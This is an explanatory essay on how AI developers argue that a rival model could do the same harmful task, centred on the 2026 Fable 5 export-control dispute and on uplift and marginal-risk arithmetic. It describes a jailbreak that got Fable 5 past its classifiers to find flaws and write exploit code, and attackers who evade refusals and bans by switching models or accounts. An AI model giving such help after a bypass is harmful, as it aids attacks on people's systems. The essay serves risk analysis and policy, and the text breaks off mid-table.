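# Counterfactual baselines in claims about AI uplift: the defence that a competitor's model can do the same

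## The claim that a rival model can do the same, and the Fable 5 case

A rival-model claim is a statement by an AI developer that a competitor's available model can do the same harmful task as its own. Developers tend to make the claim after someone shows that their model helps with something it ought to refuse, such as breaking into computers. The claim serves as a defence because, if people could already get the help elsewhere, the new model adds little danger.

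Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued throughout the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 that other models on the open market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the US government had objected to in Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and on 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended the model for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

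### From release to redeployment

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together and run on the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and it went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

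The reason for the split was hacking ability. Anthropic reported in the two models' system card (a developer's report on its safety tests) that Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable public model, on skills such as writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that watched conversations for hacking requests. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 handled it instead. A member of the public who used Fable 5 as Anthropic intended therefore got roughly the same help with cyber tasks as Opus 4.8 would give.

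Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the finding. The finding also reached the government, more or less by accident according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Their sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

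Accounts of 12 June differ slightly. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Neither side disputes the events that followed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, anywhere, access to the Mythos or Fable models, including foreign nationals on its own staff. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed online, as did all competitors' models.

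Talks in Washington stalled at first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, on the grounds that appropriate safeguards were now in place. The exemption did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

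### What Anthropic said on 12 June and on 30 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the suspension, made two separate points about other models. First, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and had found that other publicly available models could discover them too, "without requiring a bypass". Second, the company wrote that the general level of skill shown in a report it took to be the basis of the directive was "widely available from other models", this time naming one, GPT-5.5, and that the people who keep computer systems safe use this capability every day.

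Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not state on 12 June that GPT-5.5 in particular had found the flaws without a bypass. Most readers probably took the statement that way, and GPT-5.5 may well have done so. Whether it needed a bypass matters because an attacker can much more easily switch to a model that helps on request than to one that helps only people who know the right bypass.

The post of 30 June was more specific. By then Anthropic had spent two weeks going through the report with the government and Amazon, and it described two results:

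- On finding the vulnerabilities, it wrote that "many less capable models" could identify the same ones as Fable 5, and it named Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.
- On the single exploit demonstration, it wrote that every model it tested could produce the same thing. It named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

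Five of those eight models are Anthropic's own, so the evidence about competitors comes only from two OpenAI models and Kimi. If Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable 5, can reproduce the demonstration, then the demonstration was probably easy. But the Claude results can't support the argument that another developer has already made the dangerous capability available, because an attacker who used Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 would still be using an Anthropic model.

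The claim about writing the exploit covers every model, but the claim about finding the flaws covers only "many". This also seems odd at first, because exploiting a flaw sounds harder than spotting one. One possible explanation is that the smaller models can all write the demonstration once somebody has pointed them to the flaw, but some would not have found it unaided. Anthropic did not say so. Its 30 June post also did not repeat the earlier remark that the other models needed no bypass, or include the prompts or the number of attempts.

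The 12 June statement omits the exploit demonstration, unless the phrase about the "level of capability" was meant to cover it. The omission is awkward because the demonstration may have been the main concern. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, these centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", which are working demonstrations that a flaw is real. Security teams routinely write them to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can also use them as a starting point.

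More than 100 security experts and technology executives supported Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, which The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarises. The signatories accepted that Anthropic's models are good at finding security flaws but said they are not uniquely good at it, since GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could do the same. The organiser, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her, and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions an ordinary defender would ask.

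Her testimony that the researchers asked ordinary questions is stronger evidence than a signature, since it is unclear how many of the signatories had seen the report. It suggests that the work was harmless, but does not by itself show that GPT-5.5 would have answered the questions equally well.

### The government's and Amazon's accounts

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, and his department declined to comment, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that he did cite. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence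 service. Neither power specifically concerns a bypass. The law firm thought that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power, and that requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country was unprecedented.

The rest of the government's case comes mostly from unnamed officials in news reports. Anthropic made the rival-model claim directly to the administration on 12 June but did not persuade it. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One official came closer to answering the claim, telling Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

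This reply and Anthropic's claim are about different things, and both could be true. Anthropic compared the flaws and the piece of code in Amazon's report with what other models produce, while the official compared the models themselves. Someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards is using the same underlying model as a user of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the bypass worked only for easy tasks, the comparison of outputs is the relevant one. If the same bypass, or a small variation on it, would also have worked for hard tasks, Haiku 4.5's ability to match the easy ones is not reassuring. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That may be right, but it is a claim about the technique's limits, and a list of rival models that can reproduce its results is not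 evidence for it.

Anthropic's earlier publicity did not help its case. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic can consistently hold that the underlying model is exceptional and that the public version, with its safeguards, is not. But this position depends on the safeguards working, which was in dispute.

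Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the affair by immediately fixing the problem or pausing access. Others resented that it had released Fable 5 without waiting for a government clearinghouse planned under an executive order of 2 June, which had set up voluntary sharing of new models before release. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a report from the news site Semafor of a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, with the caveat that nobody outside government knows what the suspicion is based on. Anthropic disputed it and said that White House officials had never raised it with the company.

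Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest statement on the record in July. He told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments, but gave no findings in the exchange that S&P Global describes. It is therefore not publicly known whether the government ran the same tasks on GPT-5.5, or whether it thought the result would matter.

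Amazon has said even less. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that the company would not confirm to Reuters that it had spoken to officials at all. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask Amazon's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent about the Fable 5 bypass and stressed that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of other laboratories' models. This is close to Anthropic's factual claim, but the conclusion is the opposite. If several models can do a dangerous thing, one can infer either that restricting one of them is pointless or that too few have been restricted.

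### The new classifier

Although Anthropic held that the finding was harmless and that many models could match it, it trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

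The government's stated reason for lifting the controls was a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, adds that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the change. None of this amounts to official acceptance of the rival-model claim, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had changed the product and made promises.

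When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which is on both of Anthropic's lists. By the company's own tests, then, the blocked request reaches a model that can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, provided Opus 4.8 does not refuse. If Anthropic is right about the tests, the classifier does almost nothing to keep this particular help from anyone. It could still be worth having. Anthropic's stated approach is to block a wide margin of probably harmless requests so that a bypass has further to go before it reaches a harmful one. Amazon's technique had got into that margin, and a wider or better-guarded margin protects against the next bypass.

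### The terms of the argument

Safeguards include training a model to refuse, running classifiers, monitoring use, and banning accounts. Fable 5 had several of these. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days, at some commercial cost, so that it could study attempts to get around the other safeguards.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's technique is the example here, though Moussouris disputed this, holding that the model had only done what its makers built it to do. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that somebody probably would eventually.

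The baseline is the set of tools, information and models we assume a person would have without the model in question. For somebody looking for software flaws on 13 June 2026, the morning after Fable 5 became unavailable, a realistic baseline would include a search engine, the usual security software, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's defence uses this kind of baseline. A baseline could also exclude AI models, which would greatly change the estimated uplift.

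The counterfactual is what would have happened if the model had not been available. The baseline is the set of tools people could have used instead, which includes GPT-5.5. Tests of GPT-5.5's abilities cannot settle the counterfactual question of whether a particular attacker, without Fable 5, would have opened an OpenAI account and carried on.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task, or cuts the time or cost, compared with a stated baseline. For the chance of success:

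U = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

Both probabilities have to refer to the same person, the same task and the same amount of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderately skilled person has an afternoon to find a certain flaw. The chance of success is 0.9 with Fable 5 and a working bypass, 0.9 with GPT-5.5, and 0.2 with a search engine and ordinary tools. The uplift from Fable 5 is then 0 against the baseline that includes GPT-5.5 and 0.7 against the baseline without AI. Anthropic was using a baseline that includes other models when it wrote that the reported jailbreaks gave "no Mythos-specific uplift".

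Safeguards enter through the first term. Let b be the chance that a bypass works. If it fails, the request falls back to Opus 4.8, so

P(success with Fable 5) = b × P(success if the bypass works) + (1 − b) × P(success with Opus 4.8)

Take a hard task that the underlying model manages with probability 0.9 and Opus 4.8 with probability 0.1, and let Opus 4.8 be the baseline. If the bypass always works, the uplift is 0.8. If a classifier cuts b to 0.01, the chance of success is 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108, and the uplift drops to 0.008. Now take an easy task that both models manage with probability 0.9. The uplift is 0 whatever b is. On Anthropic's account the tasks in Amazon's report were of the easy sort, which is why a 99% block rate has so little effect on them, and why the government's worry makes sense only if the bypass could also have reached the hard sort. (The sum treats the block rate as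 the chance on one attempt. Attackers can try again, with different wording.)

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a source. If people make N attempts at an attack with Fable 5, each attempt succeeds with probability P, and each success does harm H on average, the absolute risk is N × P × H. Marginal risk is the expected harm that a model adds to the baseline. If N and H would be the same without the model, it is N × U × H. With 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.90 and harm of $10,000 per success, the absolute risk is $9 million. If the same people would have succeeded at a rate of 0.88 using GPT-5.5, U is 0.02 and the marginal risk is 1,000 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $200,000. If the two rates were equal, the marginal risk would be zero.

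Absolute risk and marginal risk are easy to confuse. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 "comparable to the risks of existing models". This compares two absolute risks and does not imply that the marginal risk is small, because two equally risky products can serve different people, and then the harms add up. The remark about Mythos-specific uplift in the same statement concerns marginal risk.

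### Three claims folded into one

Anthropic had more than one line of defence in June, and only one of them concerns rivals. It also argued that the work in Amazon's report was routine and defensive, in which case it would not matter who else could do it, and that the bypass was narrow. Either argument could succeed while the rival-model claim failed. The rival-model defence, taken by itself, consists of three claims:

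1. The rival model can do this task.
2. Attackers could use the rival instead.
3. So this model adds little harm.

Nearly all the evidence Anthropic offered supports the first claim. Anthropic tested what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do on the handful of vulnerabilities and the one demonstration in the report. The claim is plausible for those tasks, especially because the security experts who signed the open letter said the same and the tasks seem to have been easy.

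The second claim depends on more than what the rival model can do. Mythos 5 can do everything that Fable 5 can do on cyber tasks and more, yet it would be absurd for another developer to excuse a dangerous product by pointing to Mythos 5, since an attacker could not get it. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, likewise limited its newest models to a small group of trusted partners. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were publicly available, which counts in Anthropic's favour. So does the remark about needing no bypass, which is probably the most important part of the 12 June statement because it is the only part that addresses how a rival model would respond to the person asking. Anthropic did not discuss what an attacker would have to pay or whether the rival's developer would notice and close the account.

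The third claim is the one a government cares about, and it can be false even when the other two are true. The tasks tested may be the easiest of those the bypass unlocks. A model that is quicker or more convenient than its rivals may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which raises N in the sum above even if no single attempt becomes more likely to succeed. Even a "little" uplift can matter when there are many attempts, since an uplift of 0.02 over 100,000 attempts means 2,000 more successful attacks.

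## How a rival model's availability changes the harm

Marginal risk, the harm a new model adds to the baseline, depends on the attackers as well as what the new model and its rival can do.

### The sum

For each person who might misuse the new model, let n be the number of attempts that person makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm of a success. Let n′, p′ and h′ be the same quantities in a world where the new model is not available. Then

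Added harm = Σ (n × p × h − n′ × p′ × h′)

where the sum runs over everyone who would make an attempt in either world. If everyone is alike and the model changes only the chance of success, this reduces to the simpler N × U × H. Often it won't. Somebody who would never have tried without the new model has n′ = 0, so all the harm that person does counts as added, however good the rival is. A term can also be negative, because an attacker who picks a closely monitored model over an unmonitored one may get caught.

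The rival enters mainly through p′. Let s be the chance that a person gets usable help from the rival, r the success rate with that help, and q the success rate with no AI at all:

p′ = s × r + (1 − s) × q

Anthropic's tests of other models in June bore mostly on r, but the formula needs s as well.

Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers each make one attempt, and every success does the same harm. The success rate is 10% with the new model, 8% with the rival and 1% with no AI. Only half of the attackers can get usable help from the rival. Without the new model, 500 attackers would succeed at a rate of 8% and the other 500 at 1%, for a total of 40 + 5 = 45 successes. With it, 100 would succeed, so the new model adds 55. Comparing capability alone would give an increase of only 20, from 80 to 100, because it assumes that every attacker could use the rival.

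| What the attackers could use without the new model (invented figures) | Successes without it | Extra successes with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 10 | 90 |
| The rival, usable by half of them | 45 | 55 |
| The rival, usable by all of them | 80 | 20 |
| A rival as good as the new model, usable by half | 55 | 45 |

Even an exactly equal rival leaves 45 extra successes if half the attackers can't use it.

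The example assumes that everyone gets usable help from the new model, which is unfavourable to its developer. Suppose the new model's safeguards also stop half of the attackers. If they stop the same people as the rival's safeguards do, 500 people go from 8% to 10% and the rest stay at 1%, so the new model adds only 10 successes. If they stop the other half, the 500 people stopped by the rival's safeguards go from 1% to 10%, and the new model adds 45 successes. Two new models with equally strong safeguards can therefore add very different amounts of harm, depending on whether the methods that bypass the rival's safeguards also work on theirs.

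Counting successes can also mislead when some do more harm than others. The people a rival turns away may be mostly amateurs who would steal little, while a state agency can use whichever model it wants. In that case, the count of 55 extra successes would overstate the harm.

### What decides whether an attacker can switch

A model's refusals hinder a novice far more than a professional. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals whose direct requests for malicious code ChatGPT refused. They asked instead for harmless-looking parts, such as code that reads the credentials stored in a browser, and probably put the malware together elsewhere. Only someone who already knows how malware works can do that.

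Some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have safeguards that barely hinder misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, and that the testers got round this by trying again a few times. British and American government testers later found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they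 could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

Price is mostly a reason to switch to these models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could buy about 44 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts could make up for a lower success rate on easy tasks, but not on tasks that V4-Pro can't do at all, and V4-Pro did much worse than Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack.

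Developers of closed models can also check who their customers are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they use the models most capable of writing exploits. A rival model behind that sort of check is little use to most criminals, though a front company might get through. Ordinary accounts are much easier to get. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, use free trials and switch between accounts. A ban does little to stop these attackers, though it is a bigger obstacle for someone who has one account in their own name.

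The rival model also takes skill to use. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that an attacker would need more than the published weights to run a model of that size. They would also need computing hardware and a harness, which is software that gives the model tools it can use. An attacker without these can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but the host can then monitor and ban the customer much as OpenAI can. Only people who can run the model themselves can avoid monitoring completely.

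A rival with open weights also stays in the baseline permanently, because its developer can't recall the weights after publishing them. Anyone who has the files can copy them, train the refusals away and run the model in private. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, a step it could not have added afterwards. A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls, so the developer can retrain it, add a classifier or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter. A claim that rests on a closed rival such as GPT-5.5 can therefore go out of date as soon as the rival's developer blocks the behaviour.

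Just Security, a law and policy site, has argued that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous capabilities has them, including Chinese open-source models. This claim seems too strong. In the invented example, the rival helps half of the attackers, yet withholding the new model still prevents 55 successes. The argument holds only for a lax rival that is about as capable as the new model and easy for nearly everyone to use.

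### Attackers who used more than one model

AI companies' threat reports are the main public evidence on what attackers do when a model refuses to help them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead much as first drafted.

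So the refusal didn't stop the campaign. It is less clear whether another model took ChatGPT's place. The wider operation ran DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese open-weight models, on its own machines, but it also employed hundreds of people. The user had already drafted a plan with six elements before asking for help. The operators may have finished it by hand, in which case q was nearly as high as r and no AI model mattered much. The campaign seems to have achieved little either way. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit view counts, though it had probably not found everything.

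In other cases, the actors kept operating after OpenAI banned them. OpenAI disrupted a Russian influence operation called Stop News in 2024 and caught its operators using ChatGPT again in 2025. By then they were also trying other companies' tools to make videos, though OpenAI could not confirm which. OpenAI also banned an actor it called A2Z in 2024, and linked that actor to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI presents this as a striking example of how attackers "can hop between models". The order of events is consistent with a switch, but the actor may have been using Anthropic's models all along. Part of a third network, which posted about Philippine politics among other things, kept running on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI does not say what, if anything, the network used instead.

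Several of these cases seem to involve using different models for different tasks rather than switching from one to another. The Stop News operators had ChatGPT write prompts that they apparently fed to another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing emails and asked it how they might automate the work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether they did. Using one model to write and another to make videos doesn't show that either could replace the other, and losing one might even stop the whole operation.

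Google's evidence suggests that some attackers would rather keep using the same model than switch to a rival. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy AI-enabled malware in active operations. One later example is PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini and follows the instructions it gets back. According to the group, its operators can replace the malware's Gemini access keys remotely, so they can continue if Google blocks one. People who go to this trouble, or who cycle through dozens of accounts, presumably don't think a rival would serve them equally well, or at least find switching a nuisance.

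Google also found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication. It is highly confident that they used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, and it does not believe the model was Gemini, so another model was apparently capable enough to help them. It is unclear whether they tried Gemini first.

No one can work out s from cases like these. A company sees only what happens on its own service, where a person who gives up after a refusal looks the same as one who moves to a rival, because both stop sending requests. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign's launch only because the user came back with paperwork. The companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI reported on just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and there is no count of the attackers it missed. To estimate s, several companies would have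 to pool their records and follow a sample of refused or banned users from one service to the next.

OpenAI often attaches a baseline claim of its own to these cases. For example, it found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the Russian-speaking criminals anything they couldn't have got from public resources. That may well be true, but OpenAI reports no test of it. It also wrote that using AI for research gave the operators of the network that posted about the Philippines more convenience, but not necessarily more capability. Convenience should be counted too, since it can raise n.

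### When the rival arrives later

A rival model can affect how much harm a new model adds even if the rival is released later. In the invented example, now with 1,000 new attackers every month, an equally good model that anyone can use becomes available after five months. The new model adds 90 successes a month until then, or 450 in all, and none afterwards. Its release has brought the harm forward by five months. If the later rival is instead the 8% model that only half of the attackers can use, the monthly addition drops from 90 to 55 and stays there.

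Five months is a realistic lag for open-weight models on cyber tasks. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten or more years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It did little to optimise the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

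Other estimates are similar:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This is for general capability, on an index that combines many benchmarks.
- For cyber tasks alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.
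- Lyptus Research, whose study of 291 offensive cyber tasks The Decoder covered, arrived at about 5.7 months.

The true gap in general capability might be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testing can overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through hosting companies that may run them badly.

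These figures all describe how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, it measured some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in those two models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but still weaker than models already on public sale, such as Opus 4.8. A developer who argues in June that an open-weight rival will catch up by November is making a forecast, and such forecasts are least reliable just after a big jump.

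Defenders can use the time before rival models catch up if they get the new model before attackers do. Alex Stamos, who later organised the open letter in support of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to be able to find and exploit bugs without leaving traces for the police (Platformer, *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

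The most direct use of the time is to find and fix flaws. Anthropic and Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

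A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, though, and in the meantime attackers can use it to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Defenders who spend the window finding bugs but still take weeks to deliver the patches may lose much of the benefit.

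The harm an early release adds also depends on how well defenders use the time before a rival model arrives. If they would have fixed most of the flaws by then, releasing the new model to everyone at once brings attacks forward and also lets attackers exploit flaws that would otherwise have been gone. Just Security observes that cybersecurity is unusual because attackers and defenders can use the same skill to find flaws. Software updates do nothing against a pathogen, and AISI's figures for the lag apply only to cyber tasks.

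### Estimating the baseline first

Researchers trying to quantify these risks can estimate the baseline first, then AI's contribution. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method of this kind in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and tried it on cyberattacks.

The method starts with a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. For each scenario, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is calculated from the separate tactics that the attack requires. These factors are first estimated for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline risk. Experts then estimate how far a given score on an indicator of an AI model's abilities, such as a benchmark, would shift each factor. Because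 the experts are unsure, each answer includes a most likely value and a range. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and multiplies them (a Monte Carlo simulation), which produces a spread of possible annual damage.

To apply this scheme to the invented example, suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage. With no AI, 1% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, for a baseline of $10 million in damage. With the new model, 10% succeed and the damage is $100 million, so AI adds $90 million a year. If the model also makes attempts cheap enough that each group makes 30 a year, the damage rises to $150 million. A model can change both the number of attempts and their success rate, which is one reason to estimate the factors separately.

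The $90 million alone can't be used to test a rival-model claim, because Murray and colleagues measure from a baseline with negligible AI use. An analyst would need to run their model again for a world in which attackers have the rival but not the new model. If half of the attackers can use the rival, that run gives $45 million, and the new model adds $55 million at 20 attempts per group. An analyst who relied only on benchmark scores would get $80 million for the rival and conclude that the new model adds only $20 million, repeating the earlier mistake.

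When the inputs are uncertain, the analyst should subtract the total with the rival from the total with the new model within each random draw, then look at the spread of the differences. Nobody knows exactly how many criminal groups there are, but the number is the same in both runs unless the new model draws in more of them. If there are twice as many as the experts think, both totals double and so does the difference. If the analyst compared only the finished ranges, say $20–90 million with the rival and $50–200 million with the new model, the new model might appear to add nothing because the ranges overlap, even if it added damage in every draw.

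## Choosing the baseline

A developer can truthfully report that its model gives a lot of uplift on a task, or almost none, depending on the baseline. There are at least seven plausible baselines, each suited to a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| No AI, only the internet and human experts | How much does the model help someone who would otherwise have no AI? |
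| The technology of a fixed past date, such as 2023 | How much more can people do with the model than they could then? |
| The developer's own previous model | What does the upgrade add? |
| The best rival, as the public gets it | What does the model add for someone who would otherwise just ask the rival? |
| The best rival with its safeguards bypassed | What does it add for someone who can get past the rival's safeguards? |
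| The best open-weight model | What does it add to the help that no developer can withdraw? |
| A rival's model expected soon | What does releasing now add, compared with waiting for the rival? |

A no-AI baseline depends on what testers allow the comparison group to use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out a design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which some participants plan an attack with the model under test, others plan one without it, and experts grade the plans. If the second group may use another chatbot, it is closer to a rival baseline than a no-AI one. Testers also have to decide how much human expertise to allow, since a novice with a search engine has a much worse chance of success than a novice who can consult a retired weapons scientist.

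A 2023 baseline is not quite a no-AI baseline either. GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so the choice of month matters. Recreating 2023 technology is also awkward, because today's search engines put AI-written answers above the results.

The developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to test, since the developer has full access to both models and can run them under identical conditions. For Fable 5, that model was Opus 4.8, which users were also given when the classifiers blocked a request, so the gap between the two models was the capability that a block withheld.

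*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also lists human performance on specific tasks as a baseline. This usually means comparing a model working alone with a person working alone. The comparison shows whether the model could replace an expert, but it doesn't measure uplift, because a model could do worse than every expert and still help a novice enormously.

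"Best rival" has to mean the best at the task in question, which may not be the rival with the highest general score. It is also unclear how many rivals must be able to do the task for the defence to hold. In a post about Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic wrote that it does not want the model to find types of vulnerability that no other model can find, but that letting it find a vulnerability is beneficial if many widely available models can do so. Anthropic did not address the case where exactly one rival can, though one is enough for an attacker who knows which it is.

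### One test result, three uplifts

Suppose a new model gives a moderately skilled person a 40% chance of breaking into a certain kind of company network. All the figures here are invented.

| Baseline | Chance of success with it | Uplift from the new model | Decision the figure helps with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5% | 35 points | Whether AI help with this task is dangerous enough to need safeguards |
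| The developer's last model | 25% | 15 points | Whether the last model's safeguards are still strong enough |
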